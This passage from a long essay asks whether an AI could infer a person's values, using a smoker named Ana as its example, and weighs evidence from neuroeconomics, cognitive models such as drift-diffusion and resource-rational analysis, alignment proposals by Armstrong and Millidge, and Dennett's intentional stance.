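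Training may explain some of the conflict. *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) reviews experiments in which silencing the region left the choices of well-trained rats unchanged. But when the rats had filled up on one of the foods beforehand, the silenced rats no longer adjusted their choices normally. So the region seems to matter when an animal has to work out a value afresh from what it knows. Zhou and colleagues think its main function is to represent the structure of a situation, with value as one part of that. In one of their experiments, rats went through two sequences of odours, and neurons in the region distinguished the sequences even at points where the odour and the reward were identical.

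This could help us read values. Ana has reached for thousands of cigarettes, so she resembles the well-trained rats, and perhaps no value signal is involved when she reaches for another. A signal that appeared when she thought a choice through, but not when she acted from habit, would be closer to what most people mean by her values. However, experiments with rats and food pellets are weak evidence for this.

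*A Neural Population Code for Value in Human Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026) proposes that responses to value look messy because many neurons respond most to a particular level of value. The activity of a neuron that responds most to middling values would rise with value in an experiment that used only poor options, and fall with value in one that used only good options. A model of this kind could decode how much people valued things from brain scans that had not been used to fit it. It could also decode how uncertain the value was, and this uncertainty predicted how unstable people's preferences were. *Probabilistic neural code supports metacognition in value-based decisions in the human brain* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty decoded from brain activity predicted how unsure people said they were.

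If this is right, the AI should expect to find a probability distribution over values in Ana's brain, and a wide one if she is torn. But Hayden and Niv could accept that brain activity contains information about value. They doubt that the brain uses that information to choose, and decoding the information does not show whether it does.

Simulations have the same limitation. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), all 20 artificial networks trained on choice tasks developed units resembling offer-value, chosen-value and choice neurons. This suggests that comparing values is a natural way for a network to solve such tasks, but it doesn't show that animals face them often enough outside the laboratory to rely on the same solution.

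*The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* gives a more philosophical reply, distinguishing a common currency used in deciding from one used in learning. An animal could act from habit without consulting any values, even though a common currency had shaped the habit. Hayden and Niv accept part of this. They grant that reinforcement learning models have to add up different kinds of reward and so need a common scale for reward, though perhaps not one with all the properties economists want. If so, one might look for values in whatever supplies the reward.

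### Innate drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, places the source of reward mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain. In his 2022 essays on brain-like AI, he argues that over nine tenths of the brain by volume, including the cortex and striatum, learns nearly everything it knows during a person's lifetime. In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem learn much less, and genes build innate drives into them, such as hunger, aversion to pain and some social drives.

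Byrnes explains how such simple drives could lead to elaborate plans. When someone tastes a new kind of cake, brainstem circuits respond to the sugar with a reward signal. The learning part of the brain then links the reward to the thoughts active at the time. From then on, the thought of that cake gets a good score before any cake arrives, and so does a plan to visit the bakery, because the plan includes the cake. The brain keeps thoughts with good scores and drops those with bad ones.

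The hypothalamus is an appealing place to look for values, because its circuits are small, similar across people and open to experiment. Stimulating one small group of neurons there makes well-fed mice eat greedily. But innate drives are a poor match for a person's values. Two people with nearly the same drives can grow up to want very different things, depending on what they learn. If the AI read only Ana's drives, it would find hunger and a dislike of pain, but nothing about cigarettes. Byrnes's account places her wants in the learned scores. Her resolution would depend on the same machinery as her craving, since the thought of herself as a non-smoker also gets a good score, perhaps because of an innate drive to be admired.

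Byrnes also separates two meanings of "human values". The term can mean everything a person wants, or what the person would call their deepest values if asked, perhaps after long reflection. He thinks the first is fairly directly a question about the brain's algorithms. The second requires some philosophy to decide what counts as the right kind of asking before we can use knowledge of the brain to answer it. An online discussion of his distinction illustrates why it matters with two brothers who are addicted to cigarettes and both want to quit, though only one manages it. They would describe their values in the same way, although their behaviour leads to opposite results.

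This distinction is a problem for the circuit level even if the common-currency hypothesis is true. A signal that determines choices will, apart from noise, be highest for whatever the person chooses. When Ana takes the cigarette, the AI will find that the cigarette had the higher value, whether she had changed her mind about smoking or had slipped. Reading the signal on Sunday, when quitting scores higher, only raises again the choice that Christiano's designers faced, and the firing rates provide no basis for making it.

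### A chip as a test case

The neuroeconomists knew what they were looking for, but an AI might try to recover the brain's decision algorithm from circuit data without a prior idea of what it is. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, and applied standard neuroscience methods to it. Its "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram, could record all 3,510 transistors in the simulation, and could disable any of them and rerun the game.

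They disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of roughly 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any of about as many others had no effect. A few hundred transistors mattered for only one or two of the games, which a neuroscientist might mistake for evidence that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. The game is in the program, and the transistors carry out small general steps, such as part of an addition, that one game needs and another does not. The switching of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the pixel being drawn, although their role in producing it was very indirect. Other methods picked up real features, such as the chip's clock, but together they did not come close to explaining how the chip processes instructions.

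These methods may be more informative for brains than for chips, because a brain stores much of what it has learned in the connections between its neurons, whereas the 6502 keeps its program in separate memory. Damage to a brain circuit may therefore reveal more about what that circuit is for. The study is still a serious warning for value reading, because Jonas and Kording had the kind of complete access that Ku assumes for the AI. If Ana never reaches for a cigarette once a group of neurons is disabled, those neurons might be her desire to smoke, or they might be general machinery that the action needs.

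Ballesta and colleagues got further because they started with a proposed algorithm, in which the brain computes values and compares them, and derived an unusual prediction that they could test with recordings and electrical currents. But the idea that there were values to compare came from economists, who got it by thinking about choices.

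## The case for the cognitive level

Psychologists also start from choices, but they try to work out the steps that lead to them. Their models describe what a person represents and how she processes it. Supporters of the cognitive level think an AI should look for values at this level, because wanting something involves representing it. To resolve to quit, Ana needs some idea of quitting, which she can compare with other options and use in her plans.

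The best argument for this level is that the concept behind a desire determines how it extends to new situations. Suppose someone invents a harmless cigarette. Ana might smoke it if she had resolved to quit for her health, but she would refuse if she had resolved to stop depending on anything. Until then, both resolutions lead to the same choices, so the AI has to identify which concept she is using. The discussion under the blog post *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* contains a similar example. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would object, though today the two might accept the same treatments.

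The cognitive level can also distinguish a preference from a lapse. Perhaps Ana would have preferred the nicotine gum in her bag to a cigarette but forgot about it. Her choice looks the same whether she forgot the gum or dislikes it.

### Desires as stored representations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to believe or want something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation. He pictured these relations as boxes, each standing for a different causal role. If the representation "I no longer smoke" is in Ana's belief box, she thinks she has quit, and if it is in her desire box, she wants to quit. On this view, a desire combines with beliefs to produce action, so it is a real part of the mechanism behind her behavior.

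The main rival is dispositionalism, which holds that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that dispositions leave too much unexplained. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they think a disposition to act likewise needs a mental event to set it off, such as the activation of a representation. They also cite an experiment in which people who have to make a pile of spades and clubs from playing cards are faster and more accurate than people who have to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the piles are identical. If people represent the task in something like a language, the extra "nots" explain the difference. A dispositionalist can describe the difference but has no obvious explanation for it.

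A person can also store a representation and fail to access it. In an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a man reads an email about a closed bridge, drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only when he gets there. Schwitzgebel thinks the man partly believes the bridge is closed, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think he has stored the belief and failed to access it. If desires work the same way, there could be a fact about whether Ana's wish to quit was still stored when she reached for the packet on Wednesday. "She slipped" would then be a claim about her brain that an AI could check.

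Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue almost entirely about belief, though, and only assume that other attitudes are similar. They also think people keep beliefs in separate stores, and that a belief in one store can contradict a belief in another. If desires are stored the same way, Ana might have both a desire to smoke and a desire to quit, and knowing which one she accessed would not tell the AI which one to act on.

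Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that representationalists assume too much about how the mind is built and mistake a "cartoon sketch" for the real thing. If he is right, the AI may find no single state that is Ana's desire to quit. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that everyday talk of belief will often not match what people have stored. The AI might therefore report desires that Ana would not recognise as hers.

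### How a decision unfolds

The drift-diffusion model is one of the most successful models of the steps in a choice. We can picture it as a marker on a line between two boundaries, one for each option. Evidence about the options arrives a little at a time and pushes the marker one way or the other. The evidence is noisy, so the marker wobbles. When the marker reaches a boundary, the person chooses the option at that end.

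The drift rate is the marker's average speed and direction. In choices based on preference, it usually depends on how much more the person values one option than the other. A starting point nearer to one boundary represents a bias before any evidence arrives. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, since a wider gap makes choices slower and more consistent. The model also includes time for seeing the options and pressing a key.

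Different settings of a drift-diffusion model can produce the same proportion of choices for each option, but they predict different response times. For example, a biased starting point affects quick choices most, while a difference in drift rate also affects slow ones.

Kraemer, Fontanesi and colleagues (2020) studied forgetting in *Response time models separate single- and dual-process accounts of memory-based decisions*. Hungry students rated 48 snacks and learned which square on a screen hid each snack. After a distracting task, they chose between pairs of squares without seeing the snacks. When they remembered only one of the two snacks, they tended to choose it even if they had rated it somewhat below average.

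One explanation is that people always compare the remembered snack with a reference value for the forgotten one, but set that value too low. Another is that they sometimes compare the remembered snack with the average snack and sometimes just pick whatever they remember. The two explanations can predict almost the same choices, but they predict different response times. In a drift-diffusion model, choices are slowest when the drift rate is zero. People who set the reference value too low should therefore be slowest when the remembered snack is somewhat worse than average, while people who switch between strategies should be slowest when it is exactly average. The response times of 90 students fit the first explanation better.

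An AI that saw only the choices might conclude that these students liked the snacks they remembered more than the ones they had forgotten. With the model, it could separate how much they liked a remembered snack from their pessimism about the forgotten one. In the same way, it might discover that Ana would have preferred the gum. However, Kraemer and colleagues took the students' values from ratings the students had given beforehand, not from the decision process itself.

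Separating preference from attention has proved harder. A popular extension of the model assumes that an option counts for less while a person is looking at the other one, so it multiplies the unattended option's value by a number between 0 and 1. If this assumption were right, an AI could work out what Ana would have chosen if she had looked equally at the packet and her bag.

Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two predictions of this extension, which Krajbich had helped to develop. Multiplying by a fraction reduces a large value more than a small one, so the last snack that people look at should predict their choice better when they like both snacks a lot. It did not in any of the four datasets that could test this. People who choose against their own ratings should also have spent extra time looking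 at the snack they chose, but they had not.

Much of the data fit a model in which people decide first and then look at the chosen snack while preparing to press the key. But the model did not fully explain the link between looking time and choice, and in other experiments researchers changed people's choices by changing where they looked. So gaze seems both to influence decisions and to follow them. If the AI discounted the cigarette because Ana had been staring at it, it might be discounting her preference.

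Even the drift rate reflects more than value. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice*, which fits the model to choices about delayed and uncertain rewards, notes that the drift rate also depends on people's strategies and on which features of the options they attend to.

### Making good use of limited thought

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, propose resource-rational analysis, a method for connecting Marr's computational level to his algorithmic level. They reason that people have limited time and computing power, so we should ask which algorithm makes the best use of both.

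The analysis has four steps. Researchers state the problem that the mind is solving and the ideal solution. They then propose some basic mental operations and a cost for each. From these they work out which algorithm offers the best trade-off between accuracy and cost, and they compare its predictions with what people do. To make the trade-off precise, Griffiths and colleagues define the value of a sequence of computations *c* roughly as

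*VOC(c)* = *E*[value of the action that looks best after *c*] − *cost(c)*,

where *E* is the expected value. More thinking is worthwhile only while it improves the decision by more than it costs.

Suppose that one of two levers pays out on each turn, and that 70% of the time it is the left one. The ideal strategy is to pull the left lever every time. But if a person imagines only one outcome before each choice, and likelier outcomes come to mind more often, she will pull the left lever about 70% of the time. People often behave this way, and Griffiths and colleagues report that imagining just one or a few outcomes can be best when imagining each one takes time. An AI that modelled these limits could see that she just wants the payout, whereas one that ignored them might conclude that she likes the right lever for its own sake.

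This adds the useful possibility that Ana cares more about quitting but stopped thinking too soon. But Love objects that people fall short of the ideal for reasons other than limited capacity, and that on some tasks more sophisticated thinking makes them do worse. He also complains that when a rational model fails, its designers can change their assumptions about the person's goal until the model fits. That is a serious problem for value reading, because the goal is what the AI is supposed to discover.

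### Two proposals from AI alignment

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, looks for values in the mental models people use to compare situations. He defines a partial preference as a preference, within such a model, between two situations that differ in only one respect. The examples in *simple and composite partial preferences* include preferring one painting to another and not liking to get punched.

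Ana has few of these preferences in mind at any moment. Armstrong would therefore have the AI work out how she would respond to brief hypothetical questions that do not take her far from her normal state of mind. If the AI imagined asking her whether she would prefer her coat to smell of smoke, it might find a simple answer. Other questions set off a chain of reasoning involving several partial preferences. Armstrong's example is whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame cathedral to save a relic, given a 10% chance that all of them die.

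Each partial preference has a weight that represents its strength. The AI would extend these preferences to new situations, adjust the weights in light of Ana's meta-preferences, and combine everything into a utility function. This method can correct for some false beliefs. If Ana wants a cigarette only because she thinks it will calm her down, the AI would record a preference for being calm. If the cigarette would make her more anxious, that preference would count against smoking.

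Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models partly because he and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences. Mental models supply more information, but Armstrong admits that treating what he finds in them as someone's preferences is a normative assumption.

Partial preferences have also been hard to define precisely. Armstrong first split a situation into foreground and background variables, and took a partial preference to mean that one setting of the foreground was better than another for any fixed background. *Toy model piece #4* lists this as one of two failed attempts at a definition.

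The AI would also have to find the parts of Ana's brain that stand for "smoke" and "me". Armstrong suggests looking for internal variables that predict facts about the outside world, though he warns that a contrived enough variable can match almost anything. *Some Comments* adds that values appear only in "a narrow zone of abstraction", above biology and below population statistics, and that training an AI purely to predict people would push it towards finer descriptions. The AI would therefore need a reason other than prediction to stay at the cognitive level.

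Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives a different account of what the AI would find there. He thinks human values are mostly concepts learned through language, such as honesty or being a good parent. In his account, the cortex learns these concepts much as a language model does, by predicting what it will hear and see. Another part of the brain learns to attach good or bad feelings to them. Those feelings spread between related concepts, so someone who likes one idea can come to like another after hearing the two together often enough.

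Someone who has such a concept can use it to plan. Ana can ask what a non-smoker would do and act on the answer, even if nobody has rewarded her for it. Byrnes also gives learned thoughts a large role, but he puts more weight on the innate drives that reward them. Millidge thinks that when basic needs are met, culture does much more to determine what people pursue.

Millidge explains giving in to temptation as a mismatch between a person's concepts and habits that simple rewards have trained. The AI could then count the habit as a slip and the concept as the value. But Ana may have learned her idea of a cool smoker from films, much as she learned her idea of a responsible grandmother, so being a learned concept is not enough to make something one of her values. Millidge also calls his account speculative and expects many details to be wrong. He does not think that people maximise a utility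 function, so on his view the AI should not expect to find one in Ana's brain.

### Choosing without values

The main objection to the cognitive level is that some models of how people choose contain no values. The best-known example is the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006 for choices between gambles with similar average payoffs. For gambles that can only win money, it has three steps:

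1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, choose the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of the worst outcome. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the smaller chance.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

Suppose that gamble A offers a 30% chance of $1,000, gamble B offers a 50% chance of $550, and both pay nothing otherwise. The worst outcome is $0 in both, so the first step does not decide between them. The chance of getting nothing is 70% for A and 50% for B, a difference of 20 percentage points, so the person chooses B and stops. She never works out what either gamble is worth to her or weighs the size of a prize against its probability.

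If both chances of winning are divided by ten, A offers a 3% chance of $1,000 and B a 5% chance of $550. The chances of getting nothing are now 97% and 95%, which are too close for the second step to decide between them, so she chooses A for its larger prize. Many people switch in this way, but no utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. If we set the utility of $0 to zero, choosing B the first time means that 0.5 × *u*($550) is greater than 0.3 × *u*($1,000). Dividing both sides by ten shows that she should have chosen B again.

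Brandstätter and his colleagues reported that the priority heuristic predicted what most people chose in several published sets of gambles better than some leading theories that weigh values by probabilities. But in later experiments, people's response times and the order in which they looked up information often did not match its three steps. The heuristic is therefore probably not how people generally choose between gambles, but the objection holds if even some choices work in a similar way.

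A related objection is that preferences may not exist until someone asks about them, as Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded. On this constructed-preference view, people put together an answer from whatever comes to mind, so the wording of the question can change it. Ana may think of relaxing with friends if someone asks her about a cigarette after dinner, but of her grandchildren's lungs if the question is about smoking near them.

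People can also construct a preference to justify themselves. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which people spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose and then agreed to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later reported liking the task more than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, while those with $1 could avoid feeling dishonest only by deciding that the task had been fun. An AI that examined them afterwards might find a real representation of liking the task that would not have been there an hour earlier.

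### What defenders can say

One reply is that even the priority heuristic involves some preferences. Anyone who uses it prefers more money to less, and a smaller chance of the worst outcome to a larger one. These look a lot like Armstrong's partial preferences. They don't include a rate at which the person would trade prizes against probabilities, so the AI would find some parts of a utility function but have to get the weights from somewhere else.

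Griffiths and colleagues also reply that a simple heuristic can be the best compromise between accuracy and effort. Someone might use one because it usually gets her what she wants, even if her goal appears in none of its steps. This shows that people can use heuristics and still have values. But it doesn't help an AI find those values, because researchers have to assume a goal before they can derive the heuristic.

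Armstrong responds to the problem of constructed preferences by arguing that people construct them from something. Even if Ana has never compared two brands of nicotine gum, her general tastes, and perhaps her views about how to make such choices, could determine which she prefers. He also keeps his hypothetical questions short because questioning people can create preferences. But if people have no universal scale of value, as *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* suggests, Ana may have no fixed weights for relaxing with friends and protecting her grandchildren's lungs. In that case, the cognitive level gives the AI a better list of what she cares about than her choices would, but not a complete utility function.

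### Can researchers recover the steps?

An AI with Ku's complete model of the brain could check a cognitive model against both Ana's behaviour and her neurons. Researchers today often have only behaviour, but two projects from 2025 show how much they can learn from it.

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained very small artificial networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one choice to the next, and most of the networks for animals needed only one to four units. In a typical task, a monkey chose between two actions, one of which was rewarded more often, and the better action changed without warning. The networks predicted the animals' choices better than over 30 hand-designed models.

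Because the networks were small, the team could plot how their states changed after each outcome. In one monkey's network, when an action went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other action, whereas standard models assume it fades to zero. Adding this effect to a standard model made it almost as accurate as the network. The team also trained networks on simulated agents whose algorithms they knew. The networks predicted these agents as well as the true algorithms did, and the best networks had the right number of internal variables.

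These results are encouraging for recovering cognitive processes from behaviour, but the tasks were simple. The networks also needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each individual to beat the older models, although in one task the team reduced this to 350 by first training a larger network on many animals. More importantly, the experimenters had already decided what counted as a reward. The networks showed how a monkey learned where to find juice, but the team did not have to infer whether it wanted juice or something else.

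Marcel Binz and colleagues took the opposite approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* and used a single very large model. They built this model, Centaur, by further training a language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also worked on some new tasks.

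Critics doubt that Centaur chooses the way people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. Other critics removed the instructions from several tasks and found that Centaur still outperformed standard cognitive models on some of them, which suggests that it can rely on patterns in past choices without using the task description. Binz and colleagues can reply that accurate predictions help scientists find what their simpler models miss. But an AI that reads values needs a model that matches the process behind a person's choice as well as predicting the choice. A model like Centaur might correctly predict that Ana will reach for the packet without representing the gum she forgot.

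## The case for the intentional level

Supporters of the intentional level think that Ana herself wants to quit, not any part of her. Her wanting shows in what she says on Sunday, in the gum she buys and in her annoyance with herself on Thursday. On this view, having the desire means being someone whose behaviour others can reliably predict by supposing that she has it. A model that predicts Ana's choices but represents nothing like her wish for the gum would seem to lack something if a wish were a state inside her brain, but supporters deny that it is.

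Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity helps predict when the chair will tip over, but a physicist who takes the chair apart will not find it among the pieces. If desires are like this, an AI that searches Ana's neurons for her desire to quit is mistaken about what kind of thing a desire is, and a better scan would not help.

### Finding desires by predicting

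In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) placed his view between two others. The first holds that having a belief is like having a virus, a plain fact about what is inside a person. The second holds that it is like having style or talent, so whether someone has a belief depends on the interests of whoever is asking. Dennett thought that what people believe is an objective matter, but that one can find out only by using a certain strategy to predict their behavior and seeing how well it works.

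Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance, and he gave rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to credit people with. An interpreter first credits a person with the beliefs she ought to have, which are mostly truths that matter to her and that she has had a chance to learn. The interpreter then credits her with the desires she ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and adding whatever she sees as a means to these. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. An AI that followed these rules would start by assuming that Ana wants to live and has read the warnings on the cigarette packet. It would then credit her almost automatically with a desire to quit, but it would need an explanation involving nicotine to credit her with a desire for a cigarette.

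With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional strategy often predicts things that we have no other practical way of working out. An obvious worry is that the strategy works for anything, including the lectern in Dennett's lecture room. Dennett supposes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The strategy then predicts that it will keep still, and it does. But we learn nothing from this prediction, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

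This answer seems to make desires depend on how good the observer is at physics, an objection Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything that happens on Wall Street just by calculating how its particles move. They would not need to treat anyone there as having beliefs or desires. Stockbrokers would then seem to be believers only from the point of view of creatures who cannot do the calculation.

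Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact movements of a broker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had placed the order with countless other movements, or if someone else had placed it. Martians who did not see this would be like someone who studies an engine without realising that other kinds of spark plug would work in it.

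In another of Dennett's stories, a Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She tells the caller to buy wine on the way home, since he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the whole journey, including how the car slows at a junction five miles away and avoids a crash. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

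Ku's AI is like these Martians. It could predict the path of Ana's hand on Wednesday to the millimetre. It could also work out that, in slightly different circumstances, she would have used her other hand or taken a cigarette from a different packet. But to see that these movements belong together, it has to group them by what Ana is trying to get.

Dennett thought that a believer's insides matter. We can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so its states have little to do with temperature in particular. If we gave it eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel, there would be fewer and fewer other jobs it could do. By the time a system is as complicated as a person, its organisation leaves practically only one way to interpret it. Fodor held that the brain also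 contains a sentence-like state for each desire, which Dennett treated as a separate question. He thought in 1981 that some version of this idea would probably prove correct, but that the pattern in people's behaviour would be real either way.

### What makes a pattern real

By 1991, Dennett had a more exact account of patterns, based on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A picture made of 900 black or white dots can always be sent dot by dot, in 900 bits. The picture has a real pattern if some shorter description reproduces it, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. Otherwise, the dots are random. Dennett took a picture in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, and added different amounts of noise. When there is little noise, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions still takes fewer than 900 bits, but with enough noise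 the list becomes so long that this saves nothing.

He then turned to the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. But some groups of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" travels diagonally across the grid. In principle, one could build a computer from such objects, and by one estimate a version that could also copy itself would cover about ten trillion cells. If the computer played chess, an observer could predict the grid by tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move.

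The chess method is riskier, because the program may play badly and stray cells may wreck the machine, but it takes far less work. The example supports the intentional level well, because an observer who could see every cell and knew the one law they follow might still never notice the chess game. But it does not show that looking inside is a mistake. Someone who worked out how the gliders encode the program might find its scores for different positions, and those would be a good guide to what it is trying to do.

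### Can a part of the brain want something?

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected more strongly to looking for desires in the brain. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they followed Wittgenstein in arguing that words like "believes", "decides" and "wants" apply only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. They argued that applying these words to a brain, or to part of one, confuses a part with the whole, and called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In their view, "Ana's brain wants a cigarette" is meaningless rather than false, because nobody has said what it would be for a brain to want something.

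Dennett replied that in 1969 he had himself distinguished explanations of people from explanations of their parts, but he saw no reason to ban psychological words for the parts. Scientists often explain a clever system by dividing it into parts with simpler jobs, and describe each part as if it had a diluted kind of belief or desire. They then divide these parts further, until they reach parts simple enough for a machine to replace. He thought that only experience could show whether such talk was useful, and that it had already proved very useful.

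I expect neuroscience's findings to hold under either answer, because researchers could describe the experiments on monkeys and juice without the word "value", as links between firing rates, electric currents and choices.

Their objection is more useful as a warning about moving from "this signal was higher for the cigarette", which describes some neurons, to "Ana values the cigarette more", which describes a person who has also made a resolution.

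Dennett's reply creates a problem for the intentional level, however. If the test is whether the intentional stance helps with prediction, parts of Ana may pass it too. An AI might predict her best by treating her as a planner and a craver who take turns. It would then have to attribute two sets of desires, with no obvious reason to count either as hers.

### Economics without brains

Economists have had a similar dispute about whether facts about the brain could correct a preference inferred from choices. In 2004, Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that economics needed to study the brain. They wrote that economists had learned a lot by studying what goes on inside firms and could do the same with the consumer's mind. Gul and Pesendorfer disagreed in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005).

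*The idea of neuroeconomics*, a set of slides on joint work with Pesendorfer, gives two of the arguments. The first is that economic models assume nothing about the physiology of the brain, so evidence about the brain cannot refute them. The second is that the economist's notion of welfare is a definition, which one can replace but not disprove. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's view that risk aversion can be observed only in choices, not in a physiological examination, so on their view brain data could not correct a preference inferred from choice.

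American tourists in London sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, and nobody thinks they want to be run over. Gul and Pesendorfer can still avoid such absurd conclusions about mistakes. They suggest that a "subjective constraint" may make the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming unavailable to these tourists.

Camerer, in *The case for mindful economics*, finds this strained, because the tourists are able to look the other way. In this kind of mistake, a practised response comes out before a slower process can stop it. Psychologists already know that practice makes such mistakes rarer and that tiredness and distraction make them more common, which could help an economist decide when to distrust a choice. Camerer adds that anyone who says that choices and preferences differ must explain when they do, preferably on the basis of the person's own choices.

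Camerer also gives an example of predicting a preference from brain scans. He and his colleagues measured how much people disliked bets with unknown odds, and found that those who disliked them less had less activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. Extending this trend to zero activity, the team predicted a score of 0.85 for patients with damage to that area. The patients' choices gave a score of 0.82. The match is striking, but it is for a single prediction, and the team had used choices to interpret the brain activity.

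Other critics question which evidence Gul and Pesendorfer rule out. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because choices cannot reveal everything in its theories. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, call it arbitrary to dismiss some facts about how people process information but not others.

Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a middle position. If someone consistently chooses A over B, however the choice is presented, but a brain measure favours B, Bernheim would go by the choice and assume the measure had missed something. He points out that brain regions have no labels, so scientists count some activity as pleasure only because people choose what produces it or report pleasure at the time. The evidence for the measure therefore comes from the same choices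 and reports that it would be used to overrule.

But Bernheim thinks brain data can help when a person's choices conflict. Suppose a man chooses A when he hears a description of the options, but B when part of the description is in writing. If a brain scan shows that his visual system is damaged, we should rely on his choice of A. The scan suggests that he lacked some of the facts when he chose B, but it does not measure what he wants.

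Bernheim and Antonio Rangel apply this reasoning to addiction. One system in the brain learns which cues predict rewards, and it adjusts its forecasts whenever a reward comes as a surprise. Addictive drugs trigger the surprise signal directly, so the system keeps forecasting too much reward. Suppose a recovering alcoholic drinks whenever he is with drinkers, but at other times would happily commit to not drinking. Bernheim would rely on the commitment, because a distorted forecast probably influences the decision to drink.

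Ana's situation is very similar. If, on Sunday, she would have asked her friend to keep the packet out of sight, an AI could use facts about nicotine and the brain to discount Wednesday's choice without finding her values among her neurons. This seems the most useful proposal in the dispute. It would not cover every lapse, though, because Ana might know exactly how good the cigarette will be and still regret smoking it.

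### When everything counts as an agent

If desires are patterns in behaviour, it matters how far behaviour narrows them down. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, using a simple mathematical model inspired by Dennett.

One formal approach describes a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and sensory inputs. No one could observe the whole policy, because it includes what the system would do in situations that never arise. The approach then considers an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions with new inputs. At each step, success either occurs or does not, and the system may be unable to tell which. A policy is optimal for this environment if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. If the system's policy is optimal, one can consistently interpret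 the system as believing that it is in this environment and wanting to succeed there, even if the environment does not resemble the real one.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has such an interpretation. We can get a trivial one by assuming an environment in which the system's actions don't affect its chance of success. Every policy is then equally good and therefore optimal, so even the lectern counts as perfectly rational.

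If we try to exclude such cases by requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one, the systems that meet the requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which always do the same thing after the same history. For any such system, we can imagine an environment in which it succeeds if it acts exactly as it does, and loses any chance of success as soon as it does anything else.

A policy that involves chance cannot be the only optimal one. Suppose that Ana smokes with probability *p*, and that her chance of success is *V*(smoke) if she smokes and *V*(abstain) if she does not. Her overall chance is

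*p* × *V*(smoke) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(abstain).

This is an average, so it cannot be higher than both of the chances being averaged. If no policy can do better, the two chances must be equal, and always smoking would do just as well.

So the requirement separates predictable systems from random ones, but it doesn't show which systems are agents. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the proofs, question whether behaviour could distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. The result is also a problem for reading values. If Ana is deterministic, one interpretation that fits her behaviour perfectly is that all she wants is to do exactly what she does, including making Sunday's resolution and smoking Wednesday's cigarette. Under that interpretation, nothing she does can count as a slip.

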